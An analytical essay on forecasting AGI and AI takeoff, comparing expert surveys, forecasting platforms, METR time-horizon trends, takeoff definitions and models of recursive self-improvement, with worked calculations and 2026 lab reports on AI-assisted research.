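The cleanest evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that first surveyed AI researchers in 2016. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. It gave random subsets of respondents different versions of many questions to see how much the wording mattered, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

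One version asked about *high-level machine intelligence*, which is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other asked about *full automation of labour*, which is reached when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both versions told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

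Respondents gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. In the newest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the gap narrowed but was still 56 years, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
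| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

This gap is odd because an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or come very close. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by describing the occupations estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would take longer. But respondents were told to ignore adoption, so the question didn't include deployment, although some may have read it that way.

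Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences between the versions. Only the tasks version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations version first asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked respondents to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job will probably give a later date for "all occupations" than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. If that is the reason, the 69 years measure how much people's answers change when they think about hard cases, rather than the time between two events.

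The form of the question also affects the predicted date. The researchers asked half the respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. They asked the rest for the chance of reaching it within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34.

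Grace and colleagues combined the answers by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaging the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. This matters especially for the occupations question. If someone gives 10% within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 40% within 50, their 50% date comes from the fitted curve, not from an answer they gave. The 2116 estimate was 93 years away, well beyond the longest period that respondents in this group usually considered.

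Between 2016 and 2022, the tasks date moved one year earlier while the occupations date moved 28 years later, which is another reason to trust the occupations date less. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human level while they had worked in it. Extrapolating from those answers gave a median of 19 more years to reach human level, close to the 24 years forecast for every task.

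Only about 10% of the people invited to the newest round responded, and the 1,580 whose answers AI Impacts analysed probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. They answered almost two years before the proofs of November 2026.

### What current forecasts predict

*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a post on a Korean technology blog, compares three groups of forecasters. One is the investor Nathan Benaich, whose annual *State of AI Report* ends its latest predictions with "AGI 2027" and doesn't define AGI. Benaich grades his own predictions each year, and he counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. When a prediction had several conditions, he checked it against all of them. He can't grade "AGI 2027" that way because it has no conditions.

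The second is the panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction. In Lee's summary, the panel's AGI has to outdo a professional in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates assume that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about

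0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

Multiplying two medians gives only an approximate result. Still, the date by which the panel's experts give AGI a 50% chance must be later than 2050, though people often quote 2050 as that date.

Lee's third group is the AI Futures Project. Its December 2025 model predicted an "automated coder" in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*. By April 2026, the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected the automated coder in 2028.

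The table adds the two Metaculus questions, the latest AI Impacts survey and a personal forecast from Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report* | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes four tests, including an Atari game | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AI does an AI company's coding in place of people | 2028 |
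| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system passes four harder tests, including assembling a model car | 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | AI does nearly all software development on its own | 2031 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| AI Impacts | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
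| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outdoes top professionals at 90% of non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

Stricter definitions generally come with later dates, but the AI Impacts tasks question is an exception. It covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while the panel's definition leaves out physical work and lets AI cost five times as much. The AI Impacts standard is harder in both respects, yet its date is eight years earlier than the one the panel's experts gave. The panel's standard may be harder in another respect, because it compares AI with the top tenth of professionals, while "better than human workers" might mean only ordinary ones. Still, much of the difference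 probably comes from who answered and how the researchers asked.

Comparing two dates from one model avoids that problem, because both dates depend on the same assumptions about chips, money and research. In the AI Futures Project's model, the predicted date for superintelligence is three years and two months later than the date for the automated coder.

Sarma and colleagues expect forecasting platforms to give earlier dates than surveys, because platforms need concrete criteria, which are usually narrower than what people mean by AGI. The wording of Metaculus's "general AI" question has stayed nearly the same, but its median forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026 and 2030 in the latest listing. The definition can't explain that change, which happened mainly because forecasters changed their minds about AI.

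VentureBeat reports that Shane Legg, now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, also moved forward a timeline on 25 November 2026 that he had held for nearly two decades. He had forecast an even chance by 2028 of what he calls minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. That standard is much lower than beating the top tenth of professionals, so Legg and the median expert on the panel could both turn out to be right.

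### Disagreement about the world

In a similar example from Sarma and colleagues, a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on employment before 2045. Both may be right, because only the economist is forecasting economic effects. In such cases, asking both people the same question would remove the disagreement.

The review also identifies disagreements that would remain even if forecasters shared a definition. Some forecasters think that larger versions of today's systems will be enough for AGI, while others think it needs a new approach. A third group may accept early dates for the technology but expect companies, regulators and workers to slow its spread. Evidence can settle these disputes because they are about how the world works.

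Researchers given the same definition of AGI can still predict different dates. In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the results. The poll described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, 19% expected it in three to five years, and 4% thought it was impossible. Some of this spread may come from different readings of the definition, because "a wide range" has no exact boundary. But 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and 19% said that current methods are enough, so the researchers disagreed about the technology too.

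Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, compare the uncertainty within each expert's forecast with the disagreement between experts. The calculation uses a standard identity:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' averages

Across all the questions on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, uncertainty within each expert's forecast and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the total variance. Suppose each expert's forecast for some milestone has a standard deviation of ten years, and the average dates of those forecasts also have a standard deviation of ten years. The combined forecast then has a standard deviation of √(100 + 100), or about 14 years. If the experts all agreed on the average date, the standard deviation would fall only to ten years.

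One of the panel's questions was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The median expert gave this a 60% chance. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put it at about 81% and another quarter at 30%. The Riemann proof appeared about a year after Murphy and colleagues published these forecasts. If it counts, a forecast of 81% earns a Brier score of 0.04 and one of 30% earns 0.49. The question was worded clearly enough that we could tell which experts had been closer fourteen years before the deadline.

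*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, compares the company's staff with the American public. It found that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. The second gap is harder to interpret because the two groups do different jobs, and a programmer and a roofer could give different answers even if they agreed about AI. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in each. The staff and the public therefore seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about the effects it would have.

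Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, as did Todd himself, while the heads of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. This is only a modest reason to move the panel's dates earlier, because people who predict the next 18 months of benchmarks well may not predict the next 20 years of work well.

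### How a trend becomes a date

Some forecasters extrapolate a measured trend instead of asking people for dates. The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 16-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, though it may need only minutes for each.

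METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that the trend may have accelerated since. The UK AI Security Institute put the recent doubling time at about four months, but used METR's horizon for 80% success.

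A trend says nothing about when AGI will arrive until someone chooses a threshold. If the horizon is now H hours, the threshold is T hours and the doubling time is d months, the wait is

d × log₂(T / H) months

The table applies this to three thresholds, starting from 16 hours in March 2026.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | If each takes 4 months | If each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months (May 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
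| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months (July 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |
| Forty work-years (80,000 hours) | 12.3 | 49 months (April 2030) | 86 months (May 2033) |

Raising the threshold from a year of work to a whole career delays the predicted date by only two or three years, because the trend in task length is exponential. This helps explain why people who extrapolate such trends often worry less about definitions than survey researchers do. But these thresholds differ only in task length, and a system with a career-long horizon in software might still be unable to run a grocery shop.

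The predicted date also depends on the success rate the definition requires. If a model's horizon at 80% success is a fifth of its horizon at 50%, the horizon must double another log₂ 5, or about 2.3, times to meet a definition that requires 80%. That adds about 9 months to every date in the four-month column and 16 months to every date in the seven-month column.

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and every threshold in the table is above that. When a model passes nearly every task, the estimate depends on the few long tasks that remain. If there were ten of them, one more success would raise the pass rate on them by ten percentage points. The starting value is also only a lower limit. If the true horizon was 32 hours, every date in the table should be one doubling time earlier.

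Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the trend describes benchmark tasks, which need clear rules for success, while real work is messier. He uses data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. He finds that the horizon for real tasks inside OpenAI, at 80% success, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. As an invented example, suppose the horizon for real work is two hours and doubles every year. Reaching one work-month would then take more than six years, compared with the 14 or 24 months in the table. Naam's data cover only two companies and a few months, so they can't establish a long-term rate, but most definitions of AGI concern work that is closer to real projects than to benchmark tasks.

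The table also shows why nobody can say exactly how much of a disagreement over dates comes from the definition. Suppose Ann sets the threshold at a work-month and expects doublings every four months, while Ben sets it at a work-year and expects them every seven. Their dates are 35 months apart. If Ann adopts Ben's threshold first, her date moves by 14 months, so the definition accounts for 14 months of the gap and their views of progress for the other 21. If she adopts his doubling time first, her date moves by 10 months, so their views of progress account for 10 months and the definition for 25. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because a stricter threshold adds more time when progress is slower. Ann and Ben can avoid the problem by each publishing a date for both thresholds.

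### Forecasting under an unsettled definition

A forecaster can do the same with probabilities by listing several criteria and giving a probability for each. The numbers in this example are invented.

| By the end of 2030, AI could do | Probability | Probability if the row above comes true |
|---|---|---|
| At least half of remote jobs | 60% | – |
| At least 90% of remote jobs | 40% | 67% |
| Every remote job | 20% | 50% |
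| Every job, including physical ones | 5% | 25% |

Any system that meets one criterion also meets the one above it. For example, a system that can do 90% of remote jobs can also do half of them. The probabilities must therefore never rise from one criterion to the next one down. If a forecaster gave 20% to "at least 90%" and 30% to "every remote job", a trader could guarantee a profit. The trader would buy a ticket from the forecaster for 20 cents that pays $1 if AI can do at least 90% of remote jobs, and sell the forecaster a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if AI can do all of them. Whenever the second ticket pays out, so does the first, so the trader keeps at least 10 cents.

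The check also applies to medians, since a stricter criterion should never have an earlier median date than a looser one it includes. The AI Impacts averages fail this check if "every task" includes every task in every occupation. On average, respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2047, but only about a 15% chance that it could do every occupation by then. The 15% is a linear interpolation between their 10% and 50% dates for occupations. If everyone had understood the questions this way and answered consistently, the average for occupations would have been at least as high as for tasks, apart from sampling error.

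The rule holds only when one criterion includes everything the other requires. Metaculus's "general AI" question is harder than its "weakly general" one, but it doesn't require the Atari game, so a system could in principle meet the harder criteria first. "AI has replaced most remote workers" doesn't strictly require "AI could replace them" either, since employers sometimes cut jobs before AI can do the work.

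Many people will find it easier to start with the conditional probabilities in the last column of the table. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI can do half of remote jobs, and a 67% chance that it can do 90% of them if it can already do half. Multiplying the two gives a 40% chance that it can do 90%. This method never makes the 90% threshold more likely than the 50% threshold, because no conditional probability can exceed 100%. Readers can also see exactly where they disagree. Someone who accepts the 60% but thinks it will be very hard to get from half of jobs to 90% can change only the 67%.

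Astral Codex Ten separates capability from adoption with a conditional forecast. It gives AI an even chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. Once AI reaches that point, the forecast is a 25% chance that it will actually do half of them in less than three years, and an even chance in less than ten. Adding the two medians gives about 2044, although the median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians. A reader who expects regulation to be slow can lengthen the second period without changing the first.

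Conditional questions can also be about causes. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines would change under different levels of investment or different diplomatic outcomes, because a government can learn little from a single probability about what its own choices would do. One such question is whether AI will be able to do 90% of remote jobs by 2030 if spending on data centres halves before 2028. If the condition isn't met, nobody can score the answer, so the forecaster should also give a probability for the condition.

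Only at the end should the forecaster combine the criteria into one number, and only if somebody needs one. Suppose a bet says "AGI by the end of 2030", and the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the judge will use the first criterion in the table, 50% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. The chance of a yes is

0.2 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.1 × 5% = 36.5%

If the judge announces that AGI means 90% of remote jobs, the forecaster can use the 40% from the table without making a new forecast. The sum is valid only if the judge's choice doesn't depend on what AI can do by then. If people raise their standards each time a system meets the old ones, the chance of a yes is lower than the sum.

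The weights used for a decision should depend on what is at stake, not on how people use the word. A date halfway between the first dangerous capability and the first large job losses could be too late for a security agency and too early for an office planning unemployment benefits.

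## How the definition changes the predicted takeoff

Takeoff is the period between two levels of AI capability or impact, so a takeoff forecast needs to define both levels. Two forecasters who agree on the date of every milestone can still disagree about whether takeoff will be fast, because they measure it between different milestones.

### Three pairs of endpoints

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The two periods can't overlap, because any four years that include a one-year doubling will usually double output too. Takeoff would be slow if annual growth rose to 20% for four years and then to 100%, but fast if it jumped straight from 3% to 100%.

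In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, takeoff instead starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that employers would find it profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year. Davidson's median estimate for the length of takeoff was 2.9 years, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

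The AI Futures Project defines its stages by what AI systems can do, and the first stages concern work inside an AI company. In the first stage, an automated coder replaces all of the company's programmers. Later systems replace its researchers, then far surpass the best of them, then match top experts at virtually every cognitive task, and finally become superintelligent. In the project's December 2025 model, the last stage comes a little over three years after the first.

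| Measure | What it tracks | What could settle it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | World output | Estimates by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank | Whether AI caused the growth |
| Davidson | Share of cognitive tasks that AI could do | Tests on a list of tasks weighted by 2020 values, which nobody publishes | Whether employers could really adopt the system within a year |
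| AI Futures Project | Ability, first at AI research and then at everything | Company records for the early stages, contests with the best humans for the last | Whether outsiders can check the records |

The same takeoff can be fast by one of these measures and slow by another. Suppose AI goes from automated coder to superintelligence in ten months, but the time it takes to build factories and get permits, along with customers' caution, limits economic growth to 20% a year for the next decade. This takeoff would be very fast by the AI Futures Project's measure and slow by Christiano's.

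### How far the endpoints drive the answer

Even with one measure, the choice of percentages makes a large difference. Suppose the odds that AI can do a randomly chosen task double every year. The time from coverage a to coverage b is then

years = log₂ { [b/(1 − b)] ÷ [a/(1 − a)] }

Going from 20% to 90%, for example, raises the odds from 0.25 to 9, which is a factor of 36, or 5.2 doublings. The last column of the table shows the results if progress speeds up, so that the first doubling after 20% takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before.

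| Endpoints | Odds multiply by | Years at a steady pace | Years if doublings speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 9 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 20% to 90% | 36 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| 20% to 99% | 396 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| 20% to 100% | No limit | Never | 5.0 |

If doublings come at a steady pace, two forecasters with exactly the same curve could announce takeoffs of three and nine years because they use different endpoints. Davidson's endpoint of 100% would never be reached. If doublings speed up, that endpoint is reached after five years, and raising the final threshold from 90% to 99% adds only ten months instead of three and a half years. The choice of endpoints therefore matters less if progress accelerates, and whether it will is an empirical question.

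### How AI research could speed itself up

The usual argument for acceleration is a loop:

1. Researchers find better algorithms, so the same computing power produces a more capable model.
2. The more capable model does more of the research.
3. The extra research finds further improvements.

People often call this *recursive self-improvement*, but they disagree about when it starts. METR (2026) notes that some use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term most strictly, for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic says it hasn't reached that point. A takeoff measured from the start of "recursive self-improvement" could therefore have begun years ago or not at all.

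The loop doesn't guarantee acceleration, because each discovery can make the next one harder. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong it has to be. Growth sustains itself if its rate rises even when outside inputs, such as staff and chips, stay fixed. In their main calculation, this happens when

r × e × c > 1

Here c is how much capability rises when algorithms improve, and e is how much research effort rises when capability rises. The return to research, r, is how much algorithms improve in the long run when effort rises, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

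Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that r is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put c at about 6.5, which means tripling efficiency adds about seven ECI points. The condition then holds only if e exceeds 1/6.5, meaning each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15%.

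To estimate the actual figure, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so productivity rose by about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, tripling efficiency would raise research effort enough for a further gain of only 1.9 times, then 1.5 times, and the boost would fade. AI would keep improving as companies added chips and people, but the loop alone wouldn't sustain the acceleration.

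The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it describes only people's work, which is just part of research effort. In another survey they cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply 2 to 4% per point over the same range.

The 15% is also uncertain. One estimate in the paper is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the fourfold survey result would meet it but a twofold one still would not. The paper's conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is plausible but uncertain. The researchers also think the effect of each extra point has been increasing.

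### Why self-sustaining growth need not start at AGI

It would be convenient if the loop became self-sustaining when AI reached human level. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that no particular level of ability marks the change. His model has a reproduction number, much like that of an epidemic:

R = (share of gains that get through × boost to later research) ÷ rate at which research gets harder

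Gains grow from one generation of AI to the next if R is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. Suppose the boost is 0.3, research gets harder at a rate of 0.2, and half of the gains survive checking, training and release. R is then 0.75. If the company reorganises its reviews so that 80% survive, R rises to 1.2, even though the model is no more capable. The Decoder reports that human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic.

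Laboratories can also cross the threshold together. If each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 alone and passes on gains worth 0.4 to the other, the pair has an R of 1.1.

Even past the threshold, takeoff takes time, because a gain has to pass through a whole development cycle before it helps produce the next one. With an R of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, a small lead can grow by at most 44% a year (1.2²). The growth may also end, because in Burtsev's model research eventually gets so hard that R falls below 1 again, unless a new approach opens up.

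Fast progress is poor evidence of a self-sustaining loop, because a company can improve its models quickly by buying more chips while R stays below 1. A loop with R just above 1 may also look like ordinary progress at first.

### What the laboratories reported in 2026

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, which means that it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, which means that it does large parts of a task under close direction. It does none of the work fully autonomously.

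Five days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and its system card reported no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. The two findings are compatible. If 26% of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would go

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. To double the speed, the other 74% would also have to go about one and a half times as fast. (This treats the index as a share of working time, which may not be how Anthropic weights its tasks.)

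The jump from 1% to 26% in six months may also overstate the improvement. If many tasks were just below the "leads" level in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to that level.

Anthropic produced the 26% figure itself, using Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Independent graders might reach the same figure, but nobody has published such a check.

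In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part about AI research in an earlier Anthropic risk report. It criticised the sample size and wording of the staff survey, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI can do all the research.

Others doubt that AI has taken over the work that matters. Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, says the company's June figures show only faster coding under human control, and that AGI will need new ideas. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that models will become central to developing their successors, but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding agents to a problem increases repetition and waste. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*,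 thinks researchers have become noticeably more productive, though probably not enough for a large acceleration.

OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The company could have used those chips for experiments, so the growth shows that it values the help, but the figure doesn't measure how much OpenAI got out of it.

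### What superhuman mathematics would add

A machine that outdid every mathematician could strengthen the loop in several ways, most directly by finding better algorithms. Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying grids of numbers, and Genewein and colleagues list faster ways to do this among the things AI has already found. A method that needed 10% fewer operations and ran just as efficiently on real chips would cut the cost of that multiplication by nearly 10%.

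Learning theory could matter more, because nobody has a complete mathematical account of why large neural networks work as well as they do, and developers rely heavily on trial and error. One reply to Hilton's essay *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* suggests that a superhuman mathematician could help supply that theory and let people design networks from principles. This could free a lot of computing power. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a theory predicted the results of half the experiments, the same chips could test twice as many of the remaining ideas.

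Verified code is the third possibility. If a system supplies a proof that a program meets its specification, reviewers can read the specification instead of the program. In Burtsev's terms, that would raise the share of gains that get through. But the proof wouldn't show whether a change makes the trained model better, which is usually what developers care about most. They have to train a model to find that out, because it isn't a theorem about the code.

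This is the main reason to expect less from mathematics than from skill at AI research as a whole. If theory takes up 10% of the work, doing it instantly makes research only 11% faster, unless the theory also reduces the need for experiments. An impressive theorem can also have no practical use, as with the 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs, which suggests that there may be no single theorem that would produce a large gain.

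Computing power may limit the benefit even when the mathematics is useful. Some algorithms pay off only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model, in which capability C depends on algorithmic efficiency A and training computation T:

C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until the company has more chips. A superhuman mathematician could therefore produce ten years' worth of algorithmic improvements in a month, but the company couldn't use them until it had more data centres.

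AI research, like mathematics, also needs someone to choose the problems. The hard part is often turning an observation such as "this model forgets things" into a precise question.

The famous proofs of 2026 therefore don't show that takeoff has begun. More relevant evidence would be a model that used less computing power because of a theorem an AI had proved, especially if the saving held in the largest training runs.

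### Milestones out of order

Superintelligence can come before AGI if AI capabilities are jagged, although many takeoff forecasts assume the opposite order. Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely at first in fields where answers are easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics, with slow progress elsewhere.

Suppose there are ten equally important fields. AI reaches human level in one new field each year from 2026 to 2035, starting with mathematics, and takes two more years in each field to go far beyond the best humans. The table shows how long takeoff lasts under three pairs of definitions.

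| AGI means human level in | Superintelligence means far beyond the best in | AGI | Superintelligence | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of the ten fields | All ten | 2030 | 2037 | 7 years |
| All ten fields | All ten | 2035 | 2037 | 2 years |
| All ten fields | Six of the ten | 2035 | 2033 | −2 years |

The technology is the same in every row. A strict definition of AGI makes takeoff look fast because, by the time AI reaches human level in the last field, it is already superhuman in most of the others. In the third row, superintelligence arrives before AGI, so it makes no sense to ask how long after AGI it arrives.

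Most standard definitions of superintelligence require superhuman ability in nearly every field, so the interval from AGI to superintelligence cannot be negative if AGI requires no more than human level in those same fields. But one slow field could then make takeoff last a very long time. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that AI can become good at solving problems only with a source of those problems, and that the only source is long and difficult interaction with the real world. If so, AI could advance quickly in mathematics and programming but still need years of practice in shops to learn to run one. Genewein and colleagues likewise suggest that a series of large changes may describe the transition better than a single step when AGI arrives.

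### Separate clocks

One solution is to time each field separately, using the same test to mark the start and the end. Between July 2025 and September 2026, the best system's odds of success on FrontierMath's hardest tier doubled about every six weeks. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, they took about 12 weeks to double. At those rates, raising the success rate from 20% to 90% would take between seven and eight months on the mathematics test and over 14 months on the freelance projects.

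These rates are rough, partly because the FrontierMath problems and the freelance systems' budgets changed over time. Doubling the odds may also be harder on one test than on the other. But both rates are measured between definite start and end points, and nobody has to decide whether a system that proves theorems but fails at floor plans is an AGI.

Another solution is to time research itself. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of *effective compute* would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently algorithms use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gets 1.5 times better for its price, spending on it rises 2.5 times, and algorithms become three times as efficient:

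1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

If algorithmic progress went twice as fast, the last factor would be 9 and the total about 34, which speeds up the growth of effective compute by only 45%. Tripling that growth rate through algorithms alone would require algorithmic progress more than five times as fast as it is now. Anyone writing a forecasting question about "twice as fast AI research" should therefore specify whether it means algorithms, effective compute or the abilities of finished models.

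It should also specify whether the cause matters. More chips could double the pace without any help from AI, so a forecaster interested in the feedback loop needs figures that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, similarly finds existing evidence insufficient to forecast automated AI research, and warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

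Sarma and colleagues propose a simpler warning sign. They say governments that expect AGI to be far off should reconsider once AI has "substantially automated" more than 50% of AI research. Even this sign needs a more exact definition of "substantially automated". By Anthropic's index, the company was well below 50% in August if Claude has to lead the work for it to count, and well above 50% if collaborating is enough.
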